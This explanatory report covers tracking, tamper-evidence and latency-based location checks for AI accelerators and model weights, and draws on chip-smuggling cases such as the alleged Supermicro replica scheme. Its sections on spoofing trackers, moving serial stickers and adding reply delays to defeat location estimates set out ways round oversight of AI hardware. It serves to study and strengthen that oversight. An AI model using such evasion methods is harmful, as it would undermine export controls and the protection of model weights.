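# Physical tracking and tamper-disable signals for AI accelerators and model weights

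## What tags, beacons and tamper signals are for

Physical tracking and tamper signals are ways to monitor the hardware that trains and runs advanced AI systems. Most of that hardware consists of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation. The best known are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. A tag is a label or small radio device that identifies the object it is attached to. A beacon is a device or program that reports an object's identity, location or condition at intervals. A tamper signal reports that someone has opened or altered the hardware, and in some designs it also triggers a response, such as erasing cryptographic keys or disabling the chip.

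Tags, beacons and tamper signals are meant to address two kinds of loss. One is diversion, when a chip goes to an unauthorised place or user. The other is the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, from the drives and servers that store them.

### The scale of the losses

The United States bans the export of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were still getting computers with those chips out. Huang blamed the supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build them into machines and sell those to data centres and cloud providers (The Straits Times, *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*). He said the chips were leaking from "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges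 Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most fully documented estimate of the total computing power smuggled into China. It puts the figure at about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator used as a common unit because smugglers deal in several models.

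Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. On the export side, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, subtracted an allowance for false allegations, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each seems to handle. The two medians are fairly close, at about 530,000 and 700,000, but both depend on guesses about the unseen part of the trade. The export-side calculation, for example, allows for a detection rate anywhere from 10% to 80%. About nine tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the alleged diversion cases come from just two, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed.

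The research firm SemiAnalysis has since given a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts that to 1.5 million GPUs or more, depending on the model. SemiAnalysis has not disclosed its chip counts, so outsiders cannot check them.

There is no comparable number for weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights was known as of December 2025. But a theft could go unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Thieves have a motive, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and whoever holds the weights can run it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that a thief could remove the model's safeguards with fairly little further training.

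### The hardware, and where the weights sit in it

In Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system, each accelerator is a package small enough to hold in one hand. Manufacturers mount accelerators on circuit boards and put the boards in a server, which in this system is a flat tray about 4.5 centimetres high. Each tray holds four accelerators and two ordinary processors, according to Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components*. A rack holds 18 trays, according to Nvidia's *Appendix B*, and so contains 72 accelerators. The trays also hold removable drives small enough to fit in a pocket. Lenovo's *Technical specifications* for its version of the tray list up to eight drives of 4 terabytes each.

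The bulk of AI servers offers limited protection against smuggling. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* describes servers the size of a refrigerator that weigh several thousand pounds. Even so, in August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers into China, reportedly with forklifts and shipping containers. Smugglers can also take servers apart. The Straits Times recounts a 2025 report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used thousands of chips dismantled abroad and then brought into China. A tag on a server's case can't track chips that have been removed, so tracking them requires an identity inside each chip.

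Operators can keep a model's weights encrypted while they are stored on drives. To run the model, a server has to decrypt the weights and load them into the accelerators' own memory. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in service, they then stay in that memory for as long as the model is serving users. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Lenovo's tray has 1.15 terabytes of accelerator memory, so the whole model just fits in a single server. One removable drive can hold several copies.

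Nobody can attach a physical tag to a file of model weights. A tag on a drive will show that the drive has moved, but not that someone has copied its contents and left it in its slot. Physical protection of weights therefore means protecting the hardware that holds them and the keys that decrypt them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI laboratories against hostile states, takes this approach. It would cap the outgoing bandwidth of any enclave that holds the most sensitive weights and have staff carry larger transfers on encrypted physical media. If a courier then loses a drive, the loss is serious only if the key is lost with it.

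### Four separate questions

A verifier (the maker, owner or regulator checking the hardware) may want to know which device it is checking, where the device is, whether anyone has opened it, and whether it is allowed to run.

A printed serial number is the simplest means of identification, but it offers little protection against a determined adversary. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men tied to Supermicro staged non-working replica servers for inspectors, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, after the real machines had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, conclude from this case that inspectors should check that equipment works, and that a cryptographic reply from a powered-on chip is stronger confirmation than a sticker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*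 (2025) also treats basic serial numbers as inadequate against an adversary. It suggests using a private key inside each chip or a hardware fingerprint, which is a measurement of the small manufacturing differences that distinguish one chip from another.

Hardware can be located with a tracker on its crate or by timing a chip's replies. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to address location. Seals and sensors provide evidence that hardware has been opened. A licence gives a chip permission to run. It is a signed authorisation, limited by time or use, that the chip checks before it operates.

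Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A smuggled accelerator may be genuine, unopened and in working order, and an accelerator in the right building may have had its protections removed. Identity has some priority, because the other answers are of little use if they could belong to any chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that each licence should name the device it is for, since otherwise an owner could buy one licence and use it on a thousand chips.

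### Challenge and response

Most electronic checks on a chip are based on one short exchange between the chip and a verifier. Beforehand, the manufacturer gives the chip a private key, which should never leave it, and the verifier records the matching public key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already has keys fused onto it at manufacture. The exchange then runs as follows.

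1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number for use only once, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip signs the nonce *n* with its private key, producing a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *n*).
3. The chip returns *s*.
4. The verifier computes Verify(public key, *n*, *s*), which succeeds only if the matching private key signed that very nonce.

The nonce is there to stop a replay attack, in which someone records a valid message and sends it again later. If the nonce is 128 random bits long, an eavesdropper with a billion recorded replies has practically no chance of having one that matches a new nonce.

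The verifier learns only that something able to use that private key replied after the challenge went out. The key might have been copied. The machine on the other end might also be running a relay attack, passing each challenge to the genuine chip in another country and sending back its answers. The exchange by itself also doesn't show whether anyone has opened the server.

Designers extend this challenge-response exchange in two ways. The chip can sign more than the nonce, such as a description of its firmware or the state of a tamper sensor. A signed statement about a chip's identity and configuration is called an attestation. The verifier can also time the exchange. A reply cannot travel faster than light, so a quick one must have come from nearby. A valid signature does not show that the extra information is accurate, because the chip can sign a false sensor reading.

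### Resistant, evident, responsive

Terms for tamper protection are easy to confuse, and vendors have some incentive to blur them. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if it raises the cost of an attack beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all of them. A tamper-evident measure lets an inspector detect interference quickly and cheaply afterwards, but does not prevent it. A tamper-responsive measure (they write "tamper-respondent") acts when it detects interference, for instance by deleting keys. They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the means to defeat, so the same device could be tamper-proof against a burglar but not against an intelligence service.

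A single secure enclosure, a casing with built-in protection against physical interference, can combine all of these. Which one matters depends on what must happen after tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that tamper evidence can be enough where inspectors can visit and there is no need to prevent misuse immediately. Tamper-evident enclosures are probably also simpler to build, because they need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. For model weights, waiting for an inspection is usually unacceptable. By the time an inspector finds a broken seal a month later, the file has probably been stolen, whereas a sensor that erases the decryption key within a fraction of a second may protect it. However, such a sensor needs power. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an electronic safeguard may lapse whenever the hardware is switched off, including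 in transit, and propose batteries or a continuous power supply.

### Who the signals have to work against

A reseller buys chips, lawfully or through a front, and sells them on at a profit. The reseller has plenty of time with the chips but needs them to work afterwards and wants to avoid attention. Resellers usually rely on paperwork and labels. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* summarises three main routes traced by C4ADS, an American non-profit: purchases by Chinese research institutions, shipments through other Asian countries, and nested shell companies. Even an imperfect check is useful against a reseller if it makes smuggling more expensive, and a cryptographic identity would defeat the trick with the stickers.

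A thief or an insider is more likely to be after weights. A tamper signal helps most in this situation, because time is short and other people in the building would respond to an alarm. Insiders complicate this because opening servers may be part of their job. The draft from Thiergart and colleagues therefore asks for two people to be present in the most sensitive areas and for two to authorise critical operations. Verifiers can have insiders too. GZERO Media notes that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with the smugglers.

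The hardest case is a state that holds the hardware in its own building, on its own soil. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. Nobody will come to stop such a state when an alarm goes off. Its engineers can cut the power, ruin a hundred chips learning how the protection works, and succeed on the next. Tamper evidence also won't deter a state that doesn't mind being discovered. Existing products were mostly built for less severe threats. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the threat models for commercial accelerators leave out physical attack. Gekker and colleagues point out that FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, was not written explicitly with nation-state attackers in mind.

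Some researchers think the problem is more manageable than this suggests, because attacks on individual chips are hard to scale. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker would have to make thousands of precise physical edits to bypass them. Ansari argues that even a state could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip at once. On this view, the realistic aim, as in nuclear inspections, is for an attack to leave evidence that someone can later find.

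The argument works well for diversion, where an attacker needs a large working fleet, but it applies poorly to weights, because one successful attack on one server yields the entire file. The argument also depends on the state letting the inspectors in.

### When a device goes quiet

Many tracking schemes rely on a heartbeat, a regular signed "all is well" message whose absence raises an alarm. A missing heartbeat can mean that a chip has been smuggled, but also that its power supply has failed or a cable has been cut. Avellar and Grunewald point out that chips also cannot answer challenges during shipping and storage, when much diversion takes place. Some of the best-guarded hardware would be silent by design, since the network that Thiergart and colleagues describe has no outside connections.

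Some chips go silent because they break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, whose operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. That is only around five chips, so the rate is rough. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 chips a year to ordinary faults. If thieves took 50 more in the same year, nine out of ten silent chips would simply be broken, but if a reseller diverted 5,000, more than nine out of ten would be diverted. Silence is therefore a fair indicator of bulk smuggling from a fleet already in operation, but a poor indicator of small thefts. These figures exclude network failures, which can silence a whole data centre in a second and make silence less reliable still.

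Much depends on how the verifier responds to an anomaly, such as a missing signal. Avellar and Grunewald would have it trigger a video check or a visit, so a false alarm would take up a day of someone's work. If the owner then refuses the visit, the refusal is much better evidence than the missing signal. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of its shipments were obstructed. A system that disables hardware automatically has no such check, and O'Gara and colleagues caution that even a very low rate of false alerts could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips. Waiting longer before raising the alarm reduces the number of mistakes, but if a chip has to report only once a week, whoever takes it could have up to a week's head start.

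## Trackers, labels and seals on shipments, servers and drives

A server in a crate has no power or network connection, so it cannot respond to a challenge. Until someone installs it, evidence of its location has to come from something attached to it, such as a hidden tracker or numbered seal, or from an in-person inspection.

### How a hidden tracker works

A typical hidden tracker contains a satellite positioning receiver, a mobile-phone modem, a battery and a small processor that wakes the other parts on a schedule. The receiver only listens. Each positioning satellite, such as those of the American GPS system, broadcasts the time and its own orbit, and the receiver works out its distance from the satellite by how long the signal took to arrive. For a satellite at a known position *sᵢ*, the measured distance is

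ρᵢ = |*x* − *sᵢ*| + *c*·*b*

where *x* is the tracker's position, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the error in the tracker's clock. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs signals from at least four satellites. The clock matters because an error of one microsecond shifts every distance by 300 metres.

Positioning satellites don't receive a tracker's location, so the tracker has to send it over a mobile network, which usually takes most of the energy. Suppose each report, including the satellite fix, uses 1.5 milliamp-hours. A 5,000 milliamp-hour battery, about the capacity of a large phone's, would last for about 3,300 reports. That is four and a half months of hourly reports, or less than twelve days of reports every five minutes. A much smaller tracker with a 300 milliamp-hour battery would last about eight days with hourly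 reports. Many trackers therefore report rarely while they are still and more often once a motion sensor detects movement.

Metal is the other main limit. Satellite signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, and a steel shipping container or a server's own casing can block them. Mobile signals are stronger, but metal weakens them too, and ships at sea are out of range of masts on land. A tracker without a satellite fix can still report which mobile masts are nearby, which may locate it only to within a few kilometres but is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen. Inside a data centre, the metal racks may block a tracker's signal completely, and a tracker hidden in the packaging has probably been thrown away by then.

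Building the receiver into the chip would stop people from throwing it away, but the chip would still be in a metal rack, which can weaken the signal. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a built-in receiver as intrusive, open to spoofing and a drain on the chip's resources.

### Covert trackers in server shipments

US authorities have secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, an August 2025 Reuters story carried by The Citizen, cites two people with direct knowledge of the practice, who said it applied only to selected shipments under investigation. Five other people in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Supermicro, but not who had installed them or where along the route. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry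 and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, is typically involved, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations sometimes are too. Agents may act on administrative approval alone, but a warrant from a judge makes the tracker's data easier to use in court.

Manufacturers may or may not know about the trackers. Dell told Reuters it was not aware of any government initiative to put trackers in its shipments. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), a later version of the story in The Nation (Thailand), adds Nvidia's denial that it installs secret tracking devices in its products. Both statements are consistent with agents opening crates in transit to add trackers. US customs officers did this in 1985, when they intercepted a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment at a Houston airport.

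Two of the supply-chain sources said that one 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the shipping boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Some of the larger trackers resellers have found were about the size of a smartphone. Using several trackers makes sense because a smuggler who finds the obvious one can't be sure there are no others. The tracker inside the server is the hardest to find but has the worst reception.

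Smugglers already look for trackers. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for them. An affidavit in a US case against two Chinese nationals quotes a message to one of them about servers containing Nvidia's H200 chips: "Pay attention to see if there is a tracker on it".

If a smuggler removes a tracker, investigators still have its last reported address. A careful smuggler might mislead them by leaving the tracker running in the warehouse where the servers are supposed to be. Reuters could not determine how often the authorities use trackers in chip investigations, so it is hard to judge how well trackers work.

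### Spoofing and jamming

Freight companies use trackers against ordinary theft, with mixed results. In June 2026 thieves stole a trailer of copper wire worth about $300,000 and changed its licence plate, but missed the tracker built into it. The tracker kept transmitting and led investigators to a truck yard near Chicago, according to Kundu in *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware*.

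IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* describes a larger theft, in which a shipment of server-rack components worth around $10 million left California for Texas with an escort and a tracking application. A vehicle struck the escort, the truck drove on, and investigators found that its reported coordinates had apparently been spoofed.

An attacker can falsify a satellite position in two ways. One is to broadcast imitation satellite signals strong enough to drown out the real ones, so that the receiver calculates a wrong position. The other is to change the receiver's coordinates before they reach the people monitoring the shipment, which is a particular risk when the tracker is an app on the phone of a driver who is in on the theft. Either method could explain the Texas case.

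A digital signature made inside a sealed tracker protects against altered coordinates, but not against imitation satellite signals, because the tracker would sign the wrong position. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation messages, which makes their signals much harder to imitate, but an attacker can still record and rebroadcast genuine ones. Comparing the satellite position with other evidence helps reveal a false position, for example when a truck's reported position stays still while its motion sensor registers motorway driving and the nearby phone masts keep changing.

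Jamming is cruder than spoofing because the attacker only transmits radio noise that drowns out the satellite signals, the mobile link or both. The tracker can store any positions it still obtains and send them later, and a second tracker on a different network may keep working. Unlike successful spoofing, which raises no alarm, jamming leaves a gap in the tracking record that someone can investigate. But tunnels and steel containers also cause gaps, so a monitoring company that treated every gap as a theft would get so many false alarms that it would soon start ignoring them.

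Location data can be useful even when it arrives too late to save the cargo. *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*, a Tom's Hardware summary of a WIRED investigation, reports that freight investigators think many stolen shipments end up overseas, based partly on location pings from stolen components. Thieves might send them there because prices are higher. An Nvidia DGX B300 server that costs roughly $550,000 in the United States sells for more than $1.1 million in China.

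### Barcodes, radio tags and Bluetooth tags

Once servers reach a data centre, the operator usually tracks them with cheaper tags, mainly to manage stock. A barcode is a printed number that a scanner reads at close range. A scan shows only that the scanner read a copy of that number. Anyone with a photograph of the barcode can print another, and anyone who can peel off the label can move it to a different server.

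A passive radio tag (RFID) has a small chip and an antenna but no battery. A reader's radio signal powers the chip, which sends back its identifier by changing how the antenna reflects the signal. The better tags work over several metres, and a reader can pick up hundreds in a few seconds. This makes them well suited to tracking drives, since a full rack of the server trays described earlier can hold 144 drives. Readers at the doors can also raise an alarm when a tagged drive leaves the room.

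The simplest radio tags send the same identifier to any compatible reader, so an attacker can read it and program it into another tag. Tags that answer a fresh cryptographic challenge are much harder to copy, but they don't stop someone from removing the tag and leaving it in the rack, or from wrapping the drive in metal foil on the way out. Sites that want to prevent drive theft therefore also need searches or metal detectors at the exits.

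Battery-powered Bluetooth tags broadcast an identifier every few seconds. Receivers around the building estimate each tag's position from signal strength, typically to within a few metres, although metal racks distort the readings. This gives the operator a nearly continuous record instead of occasional scans. Another transmitter can copy a fixed identifier. Tags that change their identifiers using a secret key prevent simple copying, but an attacker can still relay a live signal from a tag elsewhere, or take the hardware and leave the tag behind.

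Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida and co-founder of Caspia Technologies, described to Semiconductor Engineering a related idea in which neighbouring computer systems ping one another, so the others can detect when one goes missing. The pings show that the machines are together but not where they are, and a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

Drives can also be checked without a tag. A server reads each drive's serial number electronically and can log when someone removes the drive. This is better evidence than a sticker, although someone able to change the drive's firmware could make it report a different number.

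### The Supermicro replicas

The Supermicro case shows how label checks can fail on a large scale. The account below comes from prosecutors. One defendant has pleaded guilty, but the allegations against the other two remain unproven.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Many of them came from the United States through Taiwan. The buyer then had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

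The size of the orders attracted attention. Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. The defendants allegedly responded by arranging for a "friendly" auditor, helping to produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for all its servers, and setting out thousands of non-working replicas in rented warehouses. In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

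That December the Commerce Department arranged an inspection of its own. Prosecutors allege that the contractor Ting-Wei Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same replicas, used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers to them and their boxes, and put them back in the manufacturer's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

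An inspector comparing stickers with a list could have found every number in the right place, but that would have shown only that the labels were there. To conclude that the servers were there too, the inspector would have had to assume that nobody had moved the labels since the factory applied them, and warm air was allegedly enough to move them. Better printing would not have helped much, because a genuine sticker can be moved as easily as a forged one. A radio tag glued to the case would have had the same weakness.

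EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in a separate Houston case allege that real equipment was stripped of its Nvidia markings at a warehouse and relabelled with a nonexistent brand, "SANDKYAN".

In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reported in August that the court had moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, but on 1 December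 EconoTimes gave his court date as 3 May 2027.

Supermicro itself is not a defendant, and an investigation led by its independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. Prosecutors are still collecting evidence and have sought information from Nvidia, as a witness, about the alleged diversion of Supermicro products, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*.

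### Seals

A seal is meant to show whether someone has opened a box, container or server since it was sealed. Adhesive seals tear or leave a visible pattern when someone peels them off. Mechanical seals include numbered bolts for container doors and wire loops that someone has to cut to get in. Whoever closes the container records the seal's number and condition, and whoever receives it checks both against that record.

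Attackers can remove a seal carefully and put it back, since heat or solvents can loosen some adhesives. They can also replace it with a counterfeit, or leave it untouched and get in another way, for example through the hinges. A seal with a random feature, such as glitter set in clear resin, is harder to counterfeit if the inspector has a photograph of the original pattern. The photograph has to travel separately from the shipment, since otherwise a thief could replace both the seal and the photograph.

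Even a perfect seal cannot show what was in the box when it was closed, so a crate of replicas could carry a genuine, intact seal. Seals are therefore most useful when a trusted person checks the contents before sealing and the next check follows soon after.

### Inspections, video and return requests

Instead of trusting an attachment, an inspector can examine the hardware. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company first sends the inspector its inventory, a map of its racks, its shipping records and the names of the staff who will be present. On arrival, the inspector checks the staff's credentials, compares a random sample of serial numbers with the records, looks for signs that someone has moved the stickers, and confirms that the equipment works. Testing the equipment would have exposed the replicas, but a warehouse may lack the power or cooling to run a modern AI server. Opening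 a few randomly chosen machines would be a reasonable substitute.

Inspectors also need to know what should be at a site. BIS has records of what exporters shipped to a customer, but these are cumulative totals, and most customers don't have to keep a current inventory for BIS. Avellar and Grunewald point out that even without a list, an inspector can notice that a building is too small for the number of chips its owner has supposedly bought. This is presumably why the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly used false leases.

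In-person inspections are limited mainly by the number of inspectors. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that they "don't really happen". The Commerce Department's visit in December 2025 suggests this is a slight exaggeration, but visits are expensive and BIS is a small agency. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and cases where another check has found something odd.

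A video walkthrough is cheaper than an on-site inspection. A member of the site's staff carries a camera through the building while a remote auditor directs them. The auditor might ask to see a particular rack, have a server opened, or have the staff member hold up a code issued a moment earlier. Unpredictable requests make it difficult to use an old recording or generate a convincing fake in real time, but they do little to expose a physical replica unless the auditor also has the machine opened or switched on. Avellar and Grunewald propose having the camera sign the time and its location, though someone could spoof the location if it comes from satellites. They rate video as moderately effective and on-site inspection as highly effective.

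They rate an untried method, the random return request, just as highly. BIS would keep a registry of chips and their owners, pick serial numbers at random, and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would examine each chip and return it. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more should not be very disruptive, and BIS could lend spares in the meantime. But if several accelerators are soldered to one board, the owner would have to send the whole board.

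The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country when the request arrived. It can't prove this, since a flight from southern China to Singapore takes only about four hours. But a smuggler would have to find the chip, get it back from whoever bought it, and take it across two borders within a day or two. Someone who has sold thousands of chips to different customers could hardly do that on demand. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring an established courier, which would make it harder to send the chip from an unauthorised place.

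A fairly small number of requests could expose large-scale diversion. If a fraction *f* of a fleet is missing and BIS asks for *k* chips at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 5% of the fleet is missing, 45 requests give a 90% chance of selecting at least one missing chip, whether the fleet has 10,000 chips or 100,000. If 1% is missing, the same chance takes about 230 requests. These figures assume that the owner cannot produce a convincing substitute. An owner could move the right serial number to another chip or send in a replica, so embassy staff would need training and equipment to check the chip itself. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

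## Locating a chip by how fast it answers

Once a chip is connected to a network, it can help show where it is, but its internet address is weak evidence. *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 accelerators with publicly exposed monitoring software, at internet addresses that location databases place in China. Lava cautioned that a proxy or tunnel could have routed the traffic through China while the hardware was elsewhere. The same method could give a smuggled chip an address in Singapore.

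Response time is harder to fake, because a signed reply that arrives within a few milliseconds must have come from nearby. Internet researchers used this principle long before anyone applied it to AI chips. Weinberg, Cho and colleagues used pings (short messages that prompt a computer to reply) to check the advertised locations of 2,269 commercial proxy servers. At least a third were in a different country from the one advertised.

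Brass and Aarne proposed a version for accelerators in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Trusted computers at known places, called landmark servers, would challenge the chips and time their replies.

### The distance bound

The time between sending a challenge and receiving the reply is the round-trip time, *T*. The chip spends part of it, *p*, on processing, mainly to compute the signature. During the rest, the signal travels to the chip and back, so it covers at least twice the straight-line distance *d* between landmark and chip. If no signal can travel faster than *v*, then 2*d* ≤ *v*(*T* − *p*), or

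*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

Light in ordinary optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km/s, or 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply 2 milliseconds after sending a request, not counting processing time, the signal has travelled at most 400 km in total, so the chip is within 200 km of the landmark. That circle includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia but not China. Sanya, on the south coast of China's Hainan island, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 20 milliseconds to reply over fibre.

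The calculation uses only the landmark's clock, so the owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock. It also holds if the challenge and the reply take different routes, since neither route can be shorter than a straight line.

*AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that signing probably takes less than a millisecond, or at least a constant time. If the landmark subtracts one millisecond too much for processing, the radius of its circle shrinks by 100 km at fibre speed, which could be enough to put a chip on the wrong side of a border. The safe choice is to subtract only the shortest possible signing time, or nothing.

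### Fibre speed or the speed of light

Radio waves in air and lasers in space travel faster than signals in fibre, at almost 300,000 km/s, the speed of light in a vacuum. Financial traders use microwave links between Chicago and New Jersey for this reason. A signal between Sanya and Singapore through one low-orbit satellite halfway would travel about 2,400 km each way and could make the round trip in about 16 milliseconds, compared with 20 by fibre. Switching between fibre and radio would add some delay, and IAPS doubts that such a route would be practical. A cautious verifier would still use the higher speed, since no equipment can exceed it. At that speed, the 2-millisecond reply places the chip within 300 km of Singapore instead of 200.

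The disadvantage is that many honest chips would fail the test. IAPS illustrates the method at fibre speed with real ping times to Osaka. The average round trip from a data centre in Tokyo takes 9.33 milliseconds, which puts a chip there within 933 km of Osaka and rules out China. A chip resold to Shanghai would take 48.48 milliseconds, which is consistent with any distance up to 4,848 km, so the verifier could not rule out China and would investigate. At the speed of light in a vacuum, however, the honest Tokyo chip could be up to 1,400 km from Osaka. Shanghai is about 1,370 km away, so the Tokyo chip would fail too. Based on a moderate amount of experimentation with real ping times, IAPS expects such failures to be frequent, perhaps in more than half of cases.

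A landmark can rule out a forbidden place only if the chip's reply arrives sooner than any reply from that place could. The table below gives the shortest possible reply time for four pairs of cities, not counting processing time.

| Landmark | Place to rule out | Approximate distance | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Sanya | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13.3 ms |
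| Osaka | Shanghai | 1,370 km | 13.7 ms | 9.1 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.67 ms |

The Tokyo chip's 9.33 milliseconds falls between Osaka's two limits. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem, because a reply from a well-connected data centre in the same city can arrive within a millisecond or two. Gdansk is much harder because the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad is so close that even a chip that really is across town from the landmark might reply too slowly to meet the limit.

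### Combining several landmarks

One landmark places a chip within a circle, and a second can narrow the area. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore. If a chip answers landmarks in both cities within 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 km of each, assuming signals travel at fibre speed. The two circles overlap in a lens about 100 km wide and 265 km long, centred on southern Malaysia. The chip can't be in Singapore, which is too far from Kuala Lumpur for so quick an answer. If the circles don't overlap at all, there is a problem, such as a landmark reporting false times or two machines answering with the same key.

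Some other methods combine the measurements with past data to calculate the most probable location. *CPV*, by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, starts with a claimed location instead of searching for an unknown one. According to O'Gara and colleagues, it picks the three landmarks that form the smallest triangle around the claimed location, then uses the delays to test whether the device is inside that triangle. Checking a claim suits export controls, where the verifier usually knows where a chip should be.

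### Why a slow reply proves nothing

The owner of a chip can easily slow its replies, for example by holding each message back or sending it on a detour. A slower reply makes the circle larger, so the chip may appear farther away, but the delay can't make a distant chip appear closer.

A landmark in a permitted place can therefore provide sound evidence of where a chip is. If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore in 2 milliseconds, it is near Singapore and so not in China. An owner who adds delay only makes the chip fail the test.

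A slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away. If a verifier put a landmark in Shanghai and treated a slow reply as evidence that the chip was somewhere else, a smuggler in Shanghai could pass by waiting 50 milliseconds before answering. A verifier can therefore show that a chip is outside a forbidden zone only by showing that it is close to a permitted location.

Systems that estimate a device's most likely position are more vulnerable because they treat a long delay as evidence of distance. IAPS cites an experiment by Gill and colleagues (2010) in which added delays moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. To place a chip at a particular false location, an attacker would need to know roughly where the landmarks were and delay the replies to each one by a different amount.

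The remedy is to set a maximum round-trip time and treat any chip that exceeds it as possibly being in a forbidden place. O'Gara and colleagues likewise suggest that regulators assume a chip is in a forbidden place when the measurements can't rule it out. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that deliberate delay could also produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps covering the whole globe.

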